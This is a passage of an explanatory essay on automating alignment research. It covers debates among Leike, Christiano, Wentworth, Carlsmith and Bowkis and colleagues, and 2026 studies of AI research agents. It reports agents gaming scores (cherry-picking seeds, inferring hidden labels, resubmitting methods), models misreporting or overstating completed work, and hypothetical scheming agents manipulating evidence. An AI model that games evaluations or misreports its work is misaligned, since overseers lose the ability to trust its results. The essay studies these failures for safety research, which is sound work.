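OpenAI's Superalignment team gave itself four years to solve alignment, according to AXRP's *24* (2023), a podcast episode with Leike. The plan was to build an AI as good at alignment research as people are, check its work, and let it solve the rest of the problem. Leike reasoned that people may never find a complete solution to alignment by themselves, but that building a researcher at the level of human experts is a more modest goal. The AI would not have to be smarter than the experts, because it could work faster and try more ideas in parallel. It would not need access to the open internet, and it could be useful without revealing everything it knew.

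Leike imagined asking a future model for a hundred or even a million alignment ideas and taking the best. With so many ideas, the highest score would be partly due to luck, as it was when Llama 2 chose among its own translations, so the judge would probably overrate the winning idea.

Leike argued that if people could not judge such ideas, they would also be unable to adopt good proposals by human researchers. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) that if people could align a superintelligence unaided, they could also align a system no more capable than themselves, which should be easier. The plan is therefore viable whenever a purely human effort is, and it would probably be faster.

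Both arguments need a qualification. One of Leike's readers pointed out that human proposals may contain honest mistakes but haven't been selected for looking safe while being unsafe. Carlsmith agrees that people usually have evidence that a colleague is trying to do good work, but may lack such evidence about an AI.

Carlsmith suggests that alignment research could run automatically while people read the results and step in when they find a problem. A critic of his essay objected that the plan would then lose much of its speed, because more computing power does not produce more checked research if people have to do the checking.

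### Wentworth and Christiano on convincing proposals

The forum discussion *[Link] A minimal viable product for alignment* contains an early debate about whether people could check alignment research done by AI. Wentworth objected that selecting proposals that look promising to a reviewer also selects proposals that fool the reviewer. Christiano replied that how serious this problem is depends on the field. He argued that in mathematics, physics and computer science, recognising a good idea is much easier than having one, whereas in other fields everything depends on complicated judgements and searching for clever arguments achieves little. He placed alignment between the two, with large differences among its branches.

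Wentworth thought those differences arose because judging is easy in fields that have robust mathematical definitions of what they study, and he thought alignment did not have them yet. Christiano answered that such definitions are themselves easier to recognise than to invent.

Wentworth then argued that, of all the possible ten-page documents that look like good alignment proposals, only a small fraction are good, because being good is an additional, complicated constraint. Another participant illustrated this by supposing that $2^{200}$ proposals look promising and $2^{100}$ of those are correct. A system that wrote a promising proposal at random would then have about a one in $10^{30}$ chance of writing a correct one.

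No author writes at random, however. Let $w$ be how many times likelier the author is to write any particular correct proposal than any particular convincing but wrong one. The share of promising proposals that are correct is then approximately

$$\frac{w}{w + 2^{100}}$$

The author needs a $w$ of $2^{100}$ to be right half the time, and about $2^{107}$ to be right 99 per cent of the time. Having the same reviewer select further does not help, because the correct and incorrect proposals have already passed that reviewer's test.

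Christiano objected that the argument applies equally to human authors. It would imply that almost everything people write that looks like good alignment work is persuasive but wrong, which he considered only partly true. The number of bad proposals doesn't determine $w$, which is the quantity that matters. Wentworth replied that human authors can observe their own reasoning, so they can trust the process as well as the result. An AI's reasoning may be so different from ours that faking a readable explanation would be easier than following one.

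Christiano agreed that fooling a reviewer is easier than doing good work if the review is short, but he expected good work to quickly become the easier option with a long review and well-informed critics. The participant who had supplied the numbers guessed that $2^{300}$ proposals might pass a quick check during training, but only $2^{150}$ would still be convincing after Christiano had thought about them for five years. By that guess, there would still be $2^{50}$ convincing proposals for every correct one.

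Christiano and Wentworth disagreed about whether better evaluation helps before it is nearly perfect. Christiano thought the quality of evaluation decides whether delegating alignment is easier than doing it. He rejected the idea that judging work is no easier than producing it unless the judge is nearly perfect, and Wentworth agreed that this was the crux. The filter formula supports Christiano because accepting a smaller share of flawed work always helps. It also supports Wentworth's worry because, if sound work is rare enough, most of what a very good judge approves can still be flawed.

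In the discussion, Leike distinguished two claims. The strong one is that people would accept no bad proposals, even if they rejected some good ones. If that were true, ordinary RLHF should in principle be enough to train the artificial researcher, but Leike thought the strong claim was probably false. He relied on the weaker claim that people with AI assistance are better at evaluating proposals than at generating them.

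Participants discussed cryptography as a test case. Christiano thought it clear that recognising a good cipher, an attack or a formal definition is easier than inventing one. Another participant answered that learning to judge can be the hard part, and roughly estimated that designing the encryption standard AES took perhaps a tenth of the effort people had spent learning which attacks a good cipher must resist. There is still no proof that AES is secure. Christiano may be right about each step, but a supervisor in a young field also has to learn how to judge the work.

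### Three kinds of research

Carlsmith avoids a single verdict on alignment research by dividing research according to how people evaluate it:

| Kind of research | How people evaluate it | Example from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Number-raising | They check whether a measurement improved | Making a model cheat less often on tests |
| Empirical | They compare interpretations with data, test predictions and check mathematics | Testing whether fine-tuning on insecure code makes a model misaligned in general |
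| Conceptual | They think and argue, without a test that settles the matter in time | Identifying new threats or devising an overall safety strategy |

The categories depend on which tests are available, not on how much imagination the work requires. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith does not count it as conceptual research, because physicists could check it with mathematics and observations. Work can also change category. Early proposals for debate between AI systems were conceptual, but researchers can now test them on real models.

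Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that people can check empirical alignment research, because they have a good record of judging empirical science. Researchers can also experiment on AI models at computer speed and look inside them, which biologists and physicists cannot do with most of what they study. People have a much weaker record on conceptual questions. Philosophers and forecasters disagree for decades, although philosophers agree somewhat more about which work is good than about which answers are true.

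He also distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process behind it. A detective may believe an alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because the suspect seems incapable of inventing it. If the suspect were a superintelligence, the same alibi would be much weaker evidence. When people cannot judge an AI's research directly, they need evidence about how the AI produced it.

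This is where Carlsmith expects automated empirical research to help with conceptual research. AI researchers could run huge numbers of experiments on methods of evaluation, and people could judge those experiments by their results. He gives several examples:

- Developers keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data. Physicists from other fields then try to reproduce the results with the model's help, using different oversight methods.
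- Researchers plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether AI assistance helps readers find them.
- Models forecast events that happened after their training data ends, so that people can score the forecasts at once.
- Developers train a model on problems of difficulty one and test it at difficulty two, to learn how it might behave at difficulty three, where they cannot check it.

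Other experiments could improve tools for reading a model's internal workings or test whether its written reasoning is honest. If these tools reliably showed that an AI was trying its best, people would have some reason to trust work they could not follow.

Each of these tests has an answer key, or at least experts who agree, so somebody has to judge whether the results apply to questions that have neither. Carlsmith accepts that the experiments are harder to run in the areas closest to conceptual alignment research. He also warns that a scheming AI could manipulate the behavioural evidence, or withhold good research it could do. He concedes that the safety case for the AI doing the research would be partly conceptual, since somebody has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk, but he is cautiously optimistic that this would not require major conceptual advances.

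### An estimate built on judgements that nobody can check

Bowkis and colleagues criticize that last step. They argue that even if the first agent is not scheming and a solution to alignment is within reach, people and agents could produce a convincing but badly mistaken case that the next agent is safe.

Their first premise is that the research has to produce an overall safety assessment. This is an estimate, based on all the evidence, of the probability that the next agent is not scheming. It might be a formal safety case, a risk report or one person's judgement. It must show a low risk and be calibrated, meaning that events given a 1 per cent probability happen about 1 per cent of the time. If the next agent will also do alignment research, the assessment must cover whether anyone will be able to evaluate that agent's work.

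Experience is a poor way to check calibration here. To be 95 per cent confident that each new agent's chance of scheming is below 10 per cent, developers would need 29 safe agents in a row and a reliable way to tell that each one was safe.

The second premise is that the assessment depends on hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. These include combining pieces of evidence that depend on each other, choosing which research to pursue, and deciding what the available measurements imply, as with the honesty tests described earlier. Developers cannot safely give a powerful AI the chance to cause a catastrophe and watch what it does, so they study substitutes, such as signals from inside the model or smaller models deliberately made to misbehave.

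Work that looks crisp can also involve fuzzy judgements. For example, an agent that searches a model for dangerous behaviour has to decide what to look for, how to design the test scenario, how to interpret the model's actions and what to report. In the early stages of automation, people would still make the most important judgements. Later, agents would invent their own concepts and measurements, and the people in charge would review the results much as a funding body reviews the results of a grant.

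The third premise is that errors in these tasks will be systematic and will escape detection even without sabotage. If people consistently make the same mistake, agents trained on their judgement will learn it, and reviewers who share it will approve the result. Unlike the belief in the aether, such a mistake may go unnoticed until developers have deployed a dangerous system.

The supporting evidence is indirect. Bowkis and colleagues cite convincing but false mathematical proofs by AI systems and a test in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed impossible coding tasks 29 per cent of the time. These cases show that models submit bad work with confidence. But researchers caught all of these errors, so the cases cannot show how many others escape detection. Bowkis and colleagues also accept that many current errors are fairly easy to catch.

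### Why an AI's mistakes may be harder to find

Human researchers make systematic mistakes too, so to show that automation makes the problem worse, Bowkis and colleagues need the further premise that reviewers are more likely to miss an AI's mistakes than a human colleague's.

Optimisation pressure is one proposed reason why alignment research done by AI may be harder to check than research done by people. Training on human feedback rewards research that looks correct to reviewers, so the errors that remain will tend to be those that reviewers overlook. This is the best-supported reason, since approval rose while accuracy fell in the training experiments with a fixed judge. People also try to impress reviewers, but training optimises an agent for approval more thoroughly.

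Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to a model that it is being tested. A reviewer could correct this in seconds but might never check the file name. Models can recognise who wrote a text from very subtle clues, so similar leaks could occur where a human reviewer would see nothing.

Agents can also write papers faster than people can read them, which pressures reviewers to hurry. Some arguments about superintelligence may rely on concepts that people cannot follow, however much time they have. Once agents design the metrics that other agents optimize for, a flaw in one metric will affect all the research that uses it.

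Apart from optimisation pressure, these reasons are mostly predictions. Bowkis and colleagues say only that AI-made research could contain more errors after review than comparable human research, and they do not estimate how many more.

### Ten papers with one assumption

Even if every paper is correct, people can combine their evidence wrongly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers by the current agent, each with evidence that the next agent is not scheming. If people treat these as independent evidence, scheming looks very unlikely. But all ten papers may depend on the same theory of how AI agents behave, for example that training selects one of many personas the model has learned. If that theory is wrong, the evidence in all ten may fail.

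A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose scheming is as likely as not before anyone sees the papers. An agent that is not scheming passes every test. A scheming agent passes half the time if the theory behind the test is right and always if it is wrong. Every paper correctly states that its theory has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. If an agent passes $n$ tests, the probability that a schemer would have done so is

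$$0.55^n \ \text{(ten separate theories)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad 0.9 \times 0.5^n + 0.1 \ \text{(one shared theory)}$$

with "ten" replaced by however many papers there are. The remaining probability of scheming follows from Bayes' rule:

| Papers | Each with its own theory | All with the same theory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 35% |
| 5 | 4.8% | 11.4% |
| 10 | 0.25% | 9.2% |
| 20 | 0.0006% | 9.1% |

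A reader who wrongly treats ten papers as independent underestimates the risk by a factor of about 36, even though each paper's stated uncertainty is correct. If the papers rely on the same theory, more papers of the same kind cannot bring the risk below 9.1 per cent. That would require evidence about the theory itself or tests that do not depend on it.

Once somebody notices that papers share a theory, it is easy to allow for. Bowkis and colleagues worry more about hidden connections. Agents with the same weights and training data may share blind spots, and so may the people who review them. Three papers can depend on each other even if no two of them do. The connections can also change suddenly. If a new agent learned to influence its own training to preserve its goals, every paper that assumed this was impossible would be undermined at the same time.

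Developers could ask an agent to select a few decisive papers, which would be easier to combine, but they would then have to trust its judgement about which papers are decisive. Bowkis and colleagues think methods from forecasting and safety engineering may help, such as diagrams of how pieces of evidence depend on each other, though people can only include the connections they know about in these diagrams.

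### Proxy tasks and oversight protocols

If people cannot reliably correct these judgements afterwards, agents must make them well in the first place. Developers could train agents on easier tasks and hope that the skill carries over. For example, they could train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, then ask it to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest.

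Predicting the results of existing honesty tests looks similar to doing alignment research that people cannot reliably check, and an agent that learns to predict those results may come to understand why models behave as they do. But if the tests measure honesty poorly, the agent only learns to predict the results of bad tests. Developers could not reliably check whether the agent's skill had carried over to the research, so they would need a theory of generalisation good enough to predict whether it would, and nobody has one.

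Developers could also use debate or another protocol that divides a hard judgement into easier ones. One obstacle Bowkis and colleagues see is that some of the parts will still be fuzzy. For example, a judge might have to decide how relevant an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model is to a much larger one, and experts may disagree. They accept that dividing the task helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often this is true in alignment research.

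The other obstacle is combining the parts. In a debate, the parts form a deductive argument, so the conclusion follows if every step is correct, but the parts of a safety assessment are probabilities that depend on each other. In the example of the ten papers, the judge could use a protocol to evaluate every paper perfectly and still arrive at 0.25 per cent instead of 9.2 per cent. This objection seems stronger than the one about fuzzy parts, because it holds even if the judge evaluates every part perfectly.

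Bowkis and colleagues suggest that an agent could regularly condense a large body of research into a few new studies, which developers would score by how well another agent could predict the original conclusions from them. People would then have less to read and fewer connections to consider. But a mistake shared by all the original papers would survive, because the other agent could predict the mistaken conclusions very well from the condensed studies.

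### Leike's reply

In his January 2026 essay *Alignment is not solved*, Leike argued that much alignment research can proceed without solving the problem of fuzzy tasks, because researchers have made progress measurable in several areas. They measure progress on weak-to-strong generalisation by the performance gap recovered. To measure the behaviour of current models, they use automated auditing, in which one AI tries to provoke misbehaviour and another scores the result. Leike calls automated auditing the best available measure of alignment, though a very imperfect one.

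He also proposed ways to compensate for an agent's poor research taste, or poor sense of which projects are worth doing. Developers could train the agent on examples of good taste. They could also let agents try many projects, keep the interesting findings and have agents replicate them many times. He wrote that even if humans still had to choose the projects, automating the engineering would save most of researchers' time.

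These suggestions help more with ordinary errors than with shared ones. Replication exposes results that were due to chance, but if every replication relies on the same wrong theory, the calculation above applies to the replications too. Keeping only the most interesting findings also favours those the judge overrates. Researchers need to know the answers to compute the performance gap recovered, and one of Leike's readers made roughly this complaint when he wrote that the metric does not reflect the hard problem.

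Jacob Pfau, who later wrote the paper with Bowkis, raised three objections in the comments. Science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, but a field staffed by copies of one model would lose that protection. Fuzzy judgements occur throughout the research, so nobody can isolate them and check them all. And as models move beyond what people have done, they will have less human work to learn good judgement from, and their training will rely more on people's unreliable preferences.

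Leike agreed that correlated errors were a concern. He expected a period in which AI does more and more of the research while people still evaluate the important results. When they notice a recurring error, they can change the agents' instructions to avoid it. He thought most of the fuzzy judgements do not matter much, but he called improving performance on fuzzy tasks one of the plan's biggest weak points. On the lack of human examples, he replied that a human-level agent does not need to go far beyond what people can do, so developers can collect data from alignment researchers. Getting much further would be a problem for the automated researcher to solve.

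Pfau answered that agents might acquire good taste that nobody can explain. A model that produces many papers' worth of work in a week could learn to spot promising research, as experienced scientists do. People would then have to either let judgement they cannot inspect guide the research or give up much of the speed that agents provide.

### The premises each side leaves standing

Leike agrees that agents are not yet good enough at fuzzy judgements, and he does not refute the premise that safety assessments depend on them. But his reply weakens the premise that errors will go undetected. While agents work at about the human level, experts can read their work and will catch many errors, including repeated ones. Experts can only correct the errors they notice, though, so they will miss mistakes they share with the agents.

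He may well be right that most fuzzy judgements matter little, but that doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a project involves 1,000 such judgements and only ten could change its conclusion. A reviewer who checks 100 at random will examine one of the ten on average. To do better, the reviewer has to make another fuzzy judgement about which ones matter.

Bowkis and colleagues reject the inference from a large amount of good research to a confident statement that the next system is safe. They do not dispute that agents can write code, run experiments and improve measurements, or that people can evaluate much of this work. Their objection therefore does not affect Carlsmith's case for automating empirical research, or his hope that such research will improve methods of evaluation.

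The remaining disagreement is partly about the standard that AI research should meet. Leike and Carlsmith want an artificial researcher as good as the best human experts. An agent can meet that standard even if it misjudges a question that people would also misjudge. Bowkis and colleagues want the safety assessment to be right, because a serious mistake may be impossible to correct. Their first three premises are strong, but they also count against an assessment written entirely by people. Their argument that automation makes things worse depends on the premise that errors made by AI are harder to find, and they have the least direct evidence for that premise.

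Researchers can test that premise on today's models. Bowkis and colleagues propose that one team have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers while another team tries to find them with AI help. They also suggest giving agents the notes and code from finished research projects whose results are too recent for the agents to know, and testing whether agents can forecast sets of events that depend on each other. The forecasting test is most relevant to the ten-papers problem because it measures how well an agent combines evidence when the outcome is known.

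## What automated alignment researchers have done so far

In 2026, several research groups gave AI agents whole research problems and published the results. In two Anthropic studies that measured success with an automatic score, the agents beat the human baselines. When human experts judged agents' answers to open-ended questions, the agents did well at the engineering and badly at the research.

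### Weak-to-strong supervision with a hidden answer key

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes how nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the problem of training a strong model with a weaker model's labels, and what they achieved. The agents had to raise the performance gap recovered (PGR), where 1 means closing the whole gap. Two small Qwen models served as the weak teacher and strong student, and the main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred.

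Each agent ran its own experiments in an isolated environment and shared findings and code with the others. It sent the student's predictions to a remote server, which held the correct labels and returned only a PGR. The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction but no set workflow, because a fixed sequence of steps had worked less well. Agents without these directions soon settled on similar ideas, but they still reached almost three times the human baseline, according to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

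For that baseline, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 in computing and model fees. The two researchers worked far fewer hours (about 110 combined, assuming eight-hour days) and were adapting known methods. So the result shows what a large, cheap search can find, but not whether an agent's typical idea is better than a researcher's.

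One of the stranger methods, with a PGR of 0.75, discards half of the training examples. It keeps those whose weak labels best fit the strong model's internal representation of the data, partly by checking whether similar examples have the same label. If the weak model labels an example differently from all similar ones, the label is probably wrong, and the strong model is not trained on it. This should remove scattered mistakes but would tend to keep mistakes that follow a consistent rule.

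Wen and colleagues write that understanding and verifying the agents' solutions took them far less time than proposing the solutions would have. Leike, a co-author, had based his plan on a similar assumption, that judging work is easier than producing it. But the researchers were reporting an impression and had not measured the difference, and they already knew from the score which solutions worked.

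The 0.97 figure is probably too high, because the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and so select for what happened to suit the test questions. To check for this, the researchers applied two of the best methods to maths and programming tasks, adjusting only their numerical settings. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on programming. The other reached 0.75 on maths but lowered performance on programming.

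One of the agents' methods showed no clear benefit at production scale. When Wen and colleagues used it to train Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's training system, the score rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical report identifies it as one that had scored 0.78 on the original task. The method uses the strong model's initial predictions to correct the teacher's labels, and Sonnet's predictions on the production data were too weak for this. The researchers suspect that they elicited those predictions poorly. They tried only one method, so the trial is weak evidence against the others.

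The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On maths, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so it had the student choose that answer and ignore the teacher. On programming, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Others repeated the training with many random seeds and kept the luckiest result, or inferred hidden labels from changes in the score. The researchers disqualified the entries they caught, but they had predicted none of these tricks. When the researchers patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Some tricks also worked on the separate test questions meant to expose them.

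### Ten failures with public benchmarks

A high PGR means that a training method works, not that any model behaves well. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, came closer to that goal by having agents train bad behaviour out of models. They chose ten failures, including sycophancy, deception, power seeking and obeying harmful requests in disguise. For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 then repeated this cycle for up to 48 hours:

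1. Read the survey and the other agents' results, and choose a method.
2. Describe the method in a short paper before seeing any result.
3. Submit the code to a monitor, which rejects methods that use benchmark data or imitate a stronger model's answers.
4. Train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
5. Send the trained model to a separate evaluator and post the score.

Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. On benchmark $b$, the score is the share of the distance to a perfect result that the method closes:

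$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, so an agent cannot make up for ignoring one benchmark by excelling on the others. A method that closes 80, 50 and 20 per cent of the distance on three benchmarks scores 43 per cent overall, while one that closes 90 per cent on two and none on the third scores zero.

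According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the best methods closed 26 to 96 per cent of the distance, depending on the failure. On all ten failures, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. This is evidence that the agents did more than fit their tests, although an untrained model is easy to beat. The methods still helped on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in nearly all cases they improved behaviour under Petri, an automated auditing tool. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

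To protect general ability, the evaluator rejected any method that clearly lowered the model's results on tests of general knowledge, school maths or following instructions. A result counted as clearly lower only if its whole 95 per cent confidence interval fell below the original model's. A method could therefore pass despite a small loss on these tests, or a large loss of an ability they do not measure.

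### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, covering seven of the ten failures. Each person had up to eight hours and could not revise an idea after seeing its results. The agents' best method, found after an average of 6.4 hours of searching, beat the best human idea on all seven. On three of the seven, no human idea passed the ability check with a score above zero.

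This comparison favours the agents, because their result is the best of about 150 methods, while people contributed about four ideas for each failure. The best of 150 equally good methods would score about 2.6 standard deviations above the average by luck alone, and the best of four about 1. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge the bias and do not treat the result as a direct comparison. They see it as support for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods and people refine them.

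In the published figures for deception, the agents' winning methods from several runs closed an average of 85 per cent of the gap, while the ideas of all six people who worked on deception closed an average of 20 per cent. But Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method did 20 per cent better than the best human idea, which implies that the best human idea closed well over half of the gap.

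Thirty runs that each began with a researcher's proposal did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. All the agents had read the same literature, including other people's ideas, so the experiment does not show that human ideas are useless to them.

### Limits of a fixed score

A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In others, agents imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan. None of these attempts became a reported result. But the monitor was another copy of Opus 4.8, so it may miss the same things as the agents. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that current research agents are not good enough at locating such cheats in research work, so 2.4 per cent is best treated as a minimum.

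In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet made more than 50 attempts in 60 hours. The best, which used only about 2,400 training examples, scored 65 per cent on Petri, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8. Petri had served as the independent test in the main experiments, but here it also supplied the signal that Sonnet was optimising. The score is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour than the same score on an independent test would be.

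An earlier version of the study was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, meaning those that researchers can already measure. The earlier text also said that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. The later text says only that evaluations specified in advance decide this, instead of open-ended human judgement. The later wording is more accurate because language models mark some of the answers, and human judgement still affected the result through the failures and benchmarks that people chose before the agents started work.

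Chen, Wen and Kirchner did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. They also point out that agents have nothing to optimise when a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. Existing tests can also miss serious problems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's automated evaluations failed to detect severe misalignment in one version of a model that was strongly inclined to join a simulated attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

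### Open questions graded by experts

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on research without a fixed score. It took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public. One was about the structure and control of language models' personas, and the other about how a model for tabular data could detect that its data had changed. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to GPUs to write a paper good enough for the conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results. They gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

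The agents surveyed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no human help. The original authors found the agents' first hypotheses similar to their own. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and gave up on them too quickly. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. Both papers reported negative findings that the evidence could not support, and both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. Another run, with GPT-5.6 Sol on the second question, failed in much the same way, though it used up its budget in just over two days.

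The agents could also ask for AI reviews. One reviewer, which saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it named many of the flaws that the human experts later criticised. Kirgis and colleagues take this as a sign that models judge research better than they produce it, but add that they cannot establish the reviewer's accuracy. Every draft was bad, so the experiment measured only $f$, the share of flawed work that the judge accepts, which was zero. A judge that rejects everything also has an $f$ of zero but has no judging advantage. Researchers could estimate $t$, the share of sound work that the judge accepts, by giving the same reviewer the original authors' papers.

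The agents never produced a good paper, so even an accurate reviewer would have had none to select. They responded to fundamental criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also gave too much weight to a more lenient reviewing tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

The sample was only two papers, judged against the high standard of a top conference. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The results were poor enough that these biases probably did not change the outcome, but they could have influenced the explanation for it.

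Other AI reviewers have also rated agents' work higher for correctness than for novelty. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), two models reviewed five papers for which agents had chosen their own research questions. Gemini 4 Argon's scores averaged 4.4 out of 5 for correctness and 3.0 for novelty, and Muse Wonder's averaged 3.8 and 2.2.

*Into the Unknown* (2026) compared this kind of grading with expert opinion. Scientists assessed anonymous follow-ups to their own papers, written by Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers then checked how well grading with a written rubric matched the scientists' views:

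| Question | Scientists' points covered by the rubric | Assessments that matched |
|---|---|---|
| Did the paper achieve its goal? | 100% | 100% |
| What are its major weaknesses? | 97% | 80% |
| Is it close to the original paper in quality or impact? | 89% | 69% |

The estimates are imprecise (the 95 per cent interval for the last one runs from 54 to 83 per cent). But the scientists answered all three questions about the same papers, so harder research cannot explain the decline. The rubrics matched the scientists' answers least often on the question with the least clear criteria.

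### Work that looks better than it is

Bad work is easier to manage if it looks bad. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt reports that AI models' bad work often doesn't look bad. The essay describes his own experience, mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and is not a controlled study. He found that the models skipped the harder parts of large tasks, claimed to have finished and played down problems. Once, he had several runs try to improve a numerical score and then asked a model to combine their approaches. One run had blatantly cheated. The model said so immediately when he asked, but it had not clearly flagged the cheating before then, and he had already wasted time on the combined version.

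A second copy of the model was a useful reviewer in simple cases. In harder ones, it sometimes failed to recognize that a write-up was misleading, occasionally even when its instructions named the exact type of cheating to look for. Greenblatt noticed that reviewers' ratings could be surprisingly unrelated to real progress, partly because runs that cheated achieved less but looked better. If this effect is strong enough, choosing the highest-rated run gives worse results than choosing one at random.

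He thought the models barely tried on tasks that are very hard to check, mainly conceptual work and writing. He suspects that training has rewarded them for work that looks successful to a grader. Such tasks are a large part of safety research, so he expects this problem to hold back safety work more than capabilities work.

Greenblatt admits that he uses the models in unusual ways, often at the limit of their abilities, and that he cannot always tell misbehaviour from incompetence. Newer models may also do better. He gave about a 70 per cent chance that these particular problems would be greatly reduced within a year, but thought similar behaviour very likely to persist where experts disagree and programs cannot check the work.

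Kirgis and colleagues saw less of this problem with Opus 4.8, a later model. They found no significant cheating in the agents' logs, and the agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Subagents misreported results five times, but the lead agent caught every case, as its instructions required. Dishonest reporting is therefore not inevitable in open-ended research, though the agents' papers still failed.

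### The same model under different judges

The agents that reduced alignment failures and those whose papers the experts rejected both ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so the model does not explain the difference in results. A likely explanation is that one kind of work is much faster to judge. A benchmark can score a method soon after half an hour of training, so the agents could try about 150 and keep the best. An expert may need days to review one paper thoroughly, which makes selecting from 150 papers impractical. With a fast and accurate judge, an agent can succeed even if most of its ideas are poor. Anthropic similarly suggests that a large number of ideas might compensate for a lack of research taste, and that evaluation could become the main bottleneck.

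But the tasks also differ in difficulty. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of the agents' methods were versions of one published technique, whereas a NeurIPS paper has to contribute something new. The human authors had spent months on their questions. An agent might fail at such research even with a perfect judge, so we cannot tell from this comparison how much of the failure comes from not having a perfect judge.

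Anthropic hopes that progress on crisp problems will help with fuzzy ones. If agents found weak-to-strong methods that worked across many domains, developers could use those methods to train agents to evaluate fuzzier work, such as planning research projects. Developers would still have no answer key for checking whether the methods had worked on these fuzzier tasks.

Researchers could separate the effect of the judge from the difficulty of the task by keeping the task the same. Agents would work on weak-to-strong supervision guided only by reviewers, without seeing their PGR scores, which researchers would compute at the end. Comparing these agents' scores with those of agents who did see their scores would measure how much seeing the scores had helped. If the methods the reviewers preferred scored higher than methods picked at random, the difference would be the reviewers' judging advantage.

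## Models that build and assess their successors

Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, but people set the task and chose the score. In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, models gradually take over both building and judging their successors. Agent 0 works with people on aligning Agent 1 and gathers evidence that Agent 1 is not scheming. If the evidence is good enough, developers deploy Agent 1, which does the same for Agent 2, and so on up to systems far more capable than any person.

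The plan resembles a proof by induction. Agent 0, the first case, must not be scheming, and every later step has to work. The hope is that if each successor is only slightly more capable than its predecessor, the predecessor will be able to do the research needed to align it. A successor is also less capable than its predecessor for much of its training, so the predecessor could check its behaviour early on and watch for changes.

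Whether the steps are small depends on how one measures them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) cites the length of software tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a person would take. This rose from about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 to an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. The second increase was about seven times as large as the first in hours, but smaller as a ratio, roughly 8-fold compared with 22-fold. Task length does not measure how much harder each successor is to judge, which is what the chain depends on.

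### Ten approvals in a row

If the agents and people cannot find a way to align the next model, and they know it, they can stop. The more dangerous outcome is a wrong pass, in which they approve a misaligned model and believe it is safe. Suppose that training produces a misaligned successor 25 per cent of the time, and that the judge accepts 20 per cent of misaligned successors. The chance of a wrong pass at each step is then 5 per cent. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one wrong pass in ten is

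$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$$

| Wrong pass at each step | At least one in 10 steps | At least one in 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 64% |
| 1% | 10% | 18% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 2% |

Smaller steps are easier to judge but more numerous, as in the chains of overseers that Engels and colleagues modelled. If developers halve the size of the steps and the chance of a wrong pass also halves, they face twenty steps with a 2.5 per cent risk each, and the total risk is still about 40 per cent. If the chance at each step instead falls to a quarter of its original value, the total falls to 22 per cent. Smaller steps therefore lower the total risk substantially only if the risk at each step shrinks faster than the step does, and nobody has measured whether it would.

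### When the whole family has the same blind spot

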